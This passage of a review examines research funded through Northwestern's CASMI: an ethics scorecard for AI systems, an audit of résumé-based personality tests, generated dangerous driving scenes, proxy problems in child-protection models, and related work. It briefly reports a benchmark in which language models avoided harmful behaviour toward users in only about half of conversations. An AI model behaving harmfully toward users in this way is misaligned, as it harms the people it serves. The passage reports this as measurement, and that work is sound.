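| Affiliation | Discomfort about privacy | 7/10 | 3/10 |

Product A is better for safety and B is better for privacy, so someone has to decide how much privacy a longer life is worth. Jenkins and Nericcio comment that A reduces privacy much more for a "marginal" gain in QALYs. Calling the gain marginal is already a judgment about the weights, and it depends on whether the 0.4 QALYs, about five months of healthy life, are a total or an average per person, which they don't specify. The gain is small if it is the total for everyone in the building, but it adds up to 400 years if it is the average for 1,000 employees.

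### The step that weighs the results

The full process in the report has a fourth step, in which the evaluator feeds the scorecard into a "multi-criteria decision analysis", a family of methods for choosing between options that differ in several ways. A simple version weights each line and adds up the results. For instance, if the officer ignores the sense of security, A is ahead by 0.4 QALYs and behind by 4 points of discomfort, so A is the better choice only if one QALY is worth more than 10 points of discomfort.

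Jenkins and Nericcio put this step outside the scope of their project, so the scorecard has no weights and no procedure for choosing them. They had good reason to be wary of a single total because, as they point out, a system that maximizes one number may sacrifice whatever that number doesn't measure. For example, a hospital program could maximize its recovery rate by admitting only patients with minor injuries.

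Their general reply to demands for a verdict is that "the analysis is not the decision". Some judgment always remains, but a tool can help by ruling out bad options and drawing attention to what matters. This fits the parole case, where the scorecard rules out one of the two options. In the face-recognition case it rules out neither, though the officer does learn what the disagreement is about.

The reply fits less well with other parts of the report. Jenkins and Nericcio hope to greatly reduce the role of intuition and give people "extraordinary confidence" in ethical analysis. But the hardest part of the face-recognition case rests on intuition, and none of the numbers has a margin of error. They also criticize rival methods for having no theory that can settle a conflict between two values, such as total wellbeing and equality. Their own list doesn't rank the capabilities, so it can't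 settle such a conflict either.

### Is it quick, and is it better than what exists?

According to Jenkins and Nericcio, a non-expert should be able to apply the method within a few hours, with expert help useful but not required. This is plausible for choosing the capabilities and measures, which mostly takes reading a list and thinking about the purpose of a field, but much less plausible for filling in the numbers. The hospital's buyer would need error rates from a clinical study and an estimate of how each error affects a patient, and both would take longer than a few hours to get. A non-expert with so little time would mostly be guessing, and precise-looking guesses could mislead more than a rough rating such as "medium".

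The report does not test the method and leaves pilot projects to future work. A trial would not be hard to design. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) tested a similar tool by having participants read either a card or a longer report about an AI system, then write an email recommending for or against adopting it. The researchers scored the emails for quality, timed the work and asked participants how usable the document was.

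Jenkins and Nericcio also say that their method improves on existing practice, including algorithmic impact assessments such as Canada's. In these, developers usually answer a questionnaire about a system's purpose, the people it affects and the steps taken to reduce risk, and the answers produce a risk score. Jenkins and Nericcio object that these assessments depend on developers' good faith, don't guarantee that affected people have a say, and use the same questions in every field. They also think the choice of impacts and weights is somewhat arbitrary.

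The scorecard does better on some of these points. Evaluators choose measures that suit the field, and readers can see a loss of privacy that a single risk score would hide. But a company could fill in a scorecard just as dishonestly as a questionnaire, and the method, like the framework, relies on practitioners instead of the people affected. Impact assessments also have the advantage of asking what developers are doing to reduce the risks and, ideally, continuing after the launch with data on what actually happened. It is reasonable to hope that the scorecard is better, but confirming this would take a test of both methods on the same system.

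Another risk is that evaluators will choose whatever is easiest to count. Jenkins and Nericcio call this "measurability bias" and cite research in which very poor people spoke less about material hardship than about powerlessness, shame and humiliation. Their own cases rely mostly on familiar measures such as life expectancy, employment and staff hours. They admit that privacy may need its own place on the list, and that accounting for harm from stereotypes may require a new capability, such as dignity or freedom from oppression.

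Nobody appears to have published work that uses, tests or criticizes the scorecard since 2023. CASMI mentions no follow-up in the scorecard's entry in *Outcomes*, the center's list of publications. The report is labeled version 0.9, and no version 1.0 seems to have appeared.

Researchers at MIT have since taken a different approach. MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* describes an October 2025 workshop where 80 experts drew up 26 categories of risk and 24 of opportunity. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 809 measures of behavior, such as whether a model helps a student reason or just does the work. One AI model played the user in 48,540 short conversations and another judged the results. The tested models showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of the relevant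 conversations but avoided the harmful behavior in only 53.1%. Unlike the scorecard's figures, these are real measurements, and they cover general-purpose chatbots, which the scorecard handles badly. However, they measure what a model does in a conversation, while the scorecard is meant to capture what happens to the user afterwards. The weighing problem also remains. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they impose no single weighting, but their public "nutrition label" still gives each model an overall grade. When they gave equal weight to each component benchmark instead of each conversation, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth at avoiding harmful behavior.

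## What the funded studies tested and found

CASMI took its research topics from gaps in the Evaluation Framework. Under the framework, evaluators ask, for instance, whether a data set represents the population it should cover. When existing methods could not answer such a question, CASMI and the researchers it consulted added it to a list. CASMI's *Research Roadmap* puts the total at about 200. The full version, from August 2022, has 19 themes: five on data, five on algorithms, four on the interaction between people and systems, and five on evaluation.

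One of the questions is "How can we assess the sensitivity of predictions to different choices of proxies?" A proxy is recorded data that stands in for something developers can't measure directly. CASMI's example is the use of health care costs as a proxy for health. Costs track health less closely among people with poor insurance, so a model trained on costs underestimates their health problems. Another question is "What approaches, methodologies, and mechanisms would allow for testing black boxes in general?" A black box is a system whose inner workings the tester can't see.

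CASMI lists 16 distinct projects. About half study how people use AI systems or are affected by them, in settings such as social work, prenatal care and assistive robotics. The rest deal with data quality, algorithm testing and evaluation methods, including the scorecard and a project on predictive policing.

### Personality tests for job candidates

Some employers use software that infers candidates' personalities from their résumés or social media profiles. Julia Stoyanovich's group at New York University audited two of these products, Humantic AI and Crystal, partly with UL money provided through CASMI. Mona Sloane, one of the researchers, described the audit at the July 2023 workshop.

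*An External Stability Audit Framework* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the products' scores were stable. Unstable scores would show that a test wasn't a valid measure of personality, but stable scores wouldn't show that it was, as Sloane said at the workshop.

The participants were 94 graduate students in technical fields, with an average age of 26. Between November 2020 and September 2021, Rhea and colleagues submitted 89 résumés, 92 LinkedIn profiles and 32 Twitter accounts, varying the input or the date between runs. They then compared how each product ranked the participants on each trait across runs. A correlation of 1 means that the order stayed the same, and 0 means that the two orders were unrelated. They flagged correlations below 0.90.

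Both products score four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (or "calculativeness"). The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the four.

| What changed between the two runs | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same résumé, submitted twice in a row) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 31 days passed (same résumé) | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| File format of the résumé | 0.82–0.92 | 0.99–1.00 |
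| Résumé replaced by LinkedIn profile | 0.23–0.53 | 0.18–0.69 |
| 7 to 10 months passed (LinkedIn profile) | 0.53–0.87 | 0.22–0.66 |

Both products passed the easiest test. However, Crystal's rankings shifted when the researchers submitted a résumé as plain text instead of a PDF, even though file format has nothing to do with personality. The largest problem was that the outcome depended on which source the employer used. A candidate who ranked high for dominance based on a résumé could easily rank low based on a LinkedIn profile.

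Humantic AI's scores also changed when a résumé included a link to the candidate's LinkedIn page. The median extraversion score was 4.14 without the link and 6.38 with it. Adding the link also raised the correlation between the extraversion rankings based on résumés and those based on LinkedIn from 0.12 to 0.58. The product was probably using the LinkedIn page as well as the résumé, which a candidate would have no reason to expect.

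The Twitter results show why stable scores alone prove little. Humantic AI gave 21 accounts exactly the same scores seven to nine months apart, but for most traits those scores had almost no correlation, or a negative one, with its scores from the same people's résumés.

People edit their LinkedIn profiles, so some of the change over several months in the last row of the table may be legitimate. Such edits don't explain the gap between résumés and LinkedIn profiles, because the researchers ran both in the same period. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product could count as a valid personality test.

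The sample was small and narrow, and the audit covered only the personality scores. The researchers had no access to employers' definitions of an ideal candidate, so they could not test whether the products discriminated against anyone or affected who got hired. The results apply to the products as they were in 2020 and 2021, and current versions may behave differently.

Stoyanovich (2023) cited the audit in a comment on New York City's rules for automated hiring tools, but there is no evidence that the city changed the rules because of it, or that either company changed its product. The group published its auditing software and later built Virny, a library that compares models on stability and uncertainty as well as accuracy and fairness.

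### Dangerous scenes for self-driving cars

Leilani Gilpin's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz generated dangerous scenes for testing self-driving software. Developers train and test this software on recorded traffic, but Xu, Mi and Gilpin (2022) point out in *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes for Testing Robustness* that the standard collections leave out errors and difficult maneuvers. Staging near-crashes on real roads would be unethical, so the group edited existing images. CASMI lists the paper among its outputs. The fullest account is a master's thesis by Xu (2023), *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes*, whose acknowledgments do not mention CASMI.

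The method, called DANGER, starts with a sequence of images in which the position of every car is known. The user picks a car and gives it a new path. For a car that weaves between lanes, the path is y = A sin(2πfx), where x is the distance along the road, A is how far the car swings to the side and f is how often it swings. One program calculates the car's new position and angle in each image, and another redraws the car to match, keeping its color and texture.

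Xu built five maneuvers: pulling out of a row of parked cars, cutting in from the opposite direction, cutting in from the next lane, weaving, and braking suddenly. Using 18 settings for each maneuver added 90 scenes to Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated copy of a well-known driving data set.

To measure how dangerous a scene was, Xu used a model that predicts the next image in a video. The score for an image is the sum of e² × (1 − h/(H − 1)) over all pixels that show a relevant object, such as a car or a person. Here e is the prediction error at that pixel, h is the pixel's height above the bottom row, and H is the height of the image. Errors near the bottom count more because objects there are usually closer. Xu then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each scene.

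Averaged over the settings, the edited scenes scored between about 1 and 3.15 times as high as the originals, depending on the maneuver. But the formula measures surprise rather than danger, so a graphical glitch can raise the score even when there is no hazard. The redrawing program sometimes made a car vanish for one image, and Xu thinks this may have caused one of the peaks in the braking scene.

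Xu also asked 100 people, recruited online, to rate sample scenes from 1 to 10. Average ratings for realism were between 7 and 8, and participants found most of the scenes risky, but not the braking scenes. Xu suspected that people had not watched the braking clips to the end because they lasted almost a minute.

CASMI's grant was for testing explanations, which is the least developed part of the work. Xu used Grad-CAM, a technique that produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. If the map is a good explanation, it should stay on a car as the car moves. In the example Xu presents, the map flickered from frame to frame even in the original video, and it broke into fragments when the edited car showed its side door. Xu had no way to quantify the instability. The fragments might also reflect a badly drawn door rather than a fault in the explanation.

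Xu suggests that these scenes could make models more robust but did not train a driving system on them to test whether it would drive more safely.

Other researchers have since stopped relying on hand-written maneuvers. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes several methods based on diffusion models, which produce an image or a path by gradually removing noise. In one, AdvDiffuser, a second model rewards behavior that leads to collisions, so the system can look for dangerous situations that no programmer thought of. Xu, Mi and Gilpin released DANGER's code for anyone to reuse, but there is no evidence that a carmaker or a standards body has done so.

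### AI advice in child protection

Kenneth Holstein's group at Carnegie Mellon University studied the possibility that a model is predicting the wrong thing, a problem that better testing alone can't fix. A child protection agency wants to know which children are in danger, but its records show only what the agency found out and did.

Suppose 100 children suffer harm in each of two equal-sized neighborhoods. The agency investigates more families in the first, so it records 80 cases there and 40 in the second. A model that predicted the records perfectly would rate the first neighborhood as twice as dangerous. The agency's interventions can also distort the records, because if a social worker's visit prevents harm, the family appears in the data as one that was never at risk.

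Guerdan, Coston, Holstein and colleagues developed a method that corrects for errors in the recorded outcome, for the effects of earlier interventions and for the way past decisions selected the cases. They tested it on data from randomized trials in health care and employment, but not on child protection cases. According to CASMI, models that corrected only for recording errors, or only for the effects of interventions, remained considerably unreliable. The method requires information about how often the records are wrong, and the researchers also found a way to estimate this when it isn't known in advance.

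In *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), the same researchers identified five ways a proxy can differ from the outcome people care about. They also reviewed earlier experiments on how people make decisions with AI and found that only a small fraction had examined these problems. If researchers in such experiments score participants against the proxy, they can count a social worker as wrong even when she has good reason to overrule the model.

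One possible remedy is to remind people of what the model doesn't know. For example, a screener might learn something from a caller's tone of voice that never enters the database. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested such reminders in an online experiment in 2023, and De-Arteaga and Holstein reported two more experiments in 2024. The reminders changed how people combined the model's prediction with their own information, but did not always improve their predictions. In the 2023 experiment, the effect also varied with how much people already knew about the subject. Involving a person, even a well-informed one, therefore does not guarantee a better decision.

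Training might help more. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which hotline staff in a Pennsylvania county have used since 2016 to help prioritize reports of child maltreatment. Interviews and observation at the agency showed that workers had little or no opportunity to learn how the tool worked or how to use it well. Holstein's group later ran a randomized online experiment on training people to weigh a prediction against information the model lacks.

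All these experiments took place online, where a bad decision harms nobody. A trial inside an agency would be more convincing. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on human and algorithmic decisions in child protection, shows that researchers can run such a trial.

The group also interviewed 16 officials who decide whether public agencies adopt AI, and worked with agencies on the *Situate AI Guidebook* (2024). The guidebook lists questions for staff to discuss before they commit to a system, covering its purpose, the law, the limits of the data and who will be responsible for it. This is probably the output agencies could use most easily. There is no evidence that any agency has adopted it, or that Allegheny County changed its tool because of the group's research.

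### Stories about the future

Nicholas Diakopoulos of Northwestern and Natali Helberger of the University of Amsterdam asked people to write short stories about the future effects of AI, to find harms missing from databases of past incidents. According to Northwestern Engineering, the aim is to explore possible futures rather than predict which will occur. Developers usually try to anticipate harms themselves, and they may overlook problems that are obvious to people with different lives.

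In the first study, from November 2023, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger asked news consumers, technology developers and content producers what negative effects they expected from generative AI in the news and how to reduce them. In a second study two months later, 106 US citizens wrote stories, either hopeful or bleak, about personal chatbots. They also explained why the effects mattered and how they related to their own values. These explanations help an evaluator because two people can describe the same chatbot and disagree about whether the result is good.

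A story shows that someone can imagine a harm, but it is weak evidence of how likely that harm is. Participants may also repeat what they have seen in films or the news, and 106 Americans are a small sample of potential chatbot users. The stories are most useful as a source of hypotheses for other researchers to test.

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) extended the method to regulation. They had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, write pairs of stories about AI in the media. One story in each pair was set before the transparency rules in Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, and the other after. According to CASMI, 234 people then rated the stories for severity, plausibility, the size of the effect and the impact on vulnerable groups. If people rate the later story as less severe, they presumably think the rules would help.

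This is much easier than waiting to see what a law does, and it lets researchers compare several drafts. But the ratings depend on how well the model predicts the law's effects. If GPT-4's stories showed companies complying, the law would look effective even if companies ignored it in practice. Using a model to write the stories also abandons part of the original aim, which was to collect the views of many different people. There is no evidence that the studies changed the AI Act or any company's product.

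### Results from the other grants

A large model adapted to a narrow task may answer confidently when given text unlike its training data, such as a legal contract sent to a program that sorts film reviews. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), from Sharon Yixuan Li's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, tested whether a language model could detect such cases without extra training. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the detector flags a new text if its numbers are far from those of familiar texts. CASMI reports that this worked almost perfectly when the subject matter changed. The result doesn't cover subtler changes, such as a new kind of review, and the models tested date from before 2024.

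Ghosal and Li (2023) studied image models that rely on coincidences in their training data, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them. Among the models they tested, larger ones with more pre-training data were considerably more robust to these coincidences. Adapting a large existing model can therefore reduce some risks, although it can also pass risks on.

Several groups worked on fairness. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2023), Guha, Arif Khan, Stoyanovich and colleagues studied whether automated data cleaning affects the fairness of a model's decisions. Cleaning might, for instance, delete incomplete records that come mostly from one group. At Purdue, Surve and Pradhan (2024) built FairDebugger, which looks for the training examples responsible for a model's unfair results. It uses "machine unlearning", a way to estimate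 how a model would behave if it had not been trained on certain data.

Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2023) removed features that carried racial bias from models used to plan police patrols, while keeping accuracy high. However, accuracy is a doubtful measure here for the same reason as in child protection. If police recorded more crime in some neighborhoods because they patrolled them more, a model's predictions can match the records and still lead to patrols in the wrong places.

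Stevie Chancellor's project at Minnesota led to a 2024 study of how people move between sources when they look for mental health information, which included suggestions for designers. Jacob Thebault-Spieker's project at Wisconsin compared rural and urban areas and found gaps in the data on road safety, according to Northwestern Engineering. CASMI's list of outputs names no publication from the projects on dark patterns, prenatal stress or tracking the origins of data. The newest item on the list is from September 2024, so later papers may be missing.
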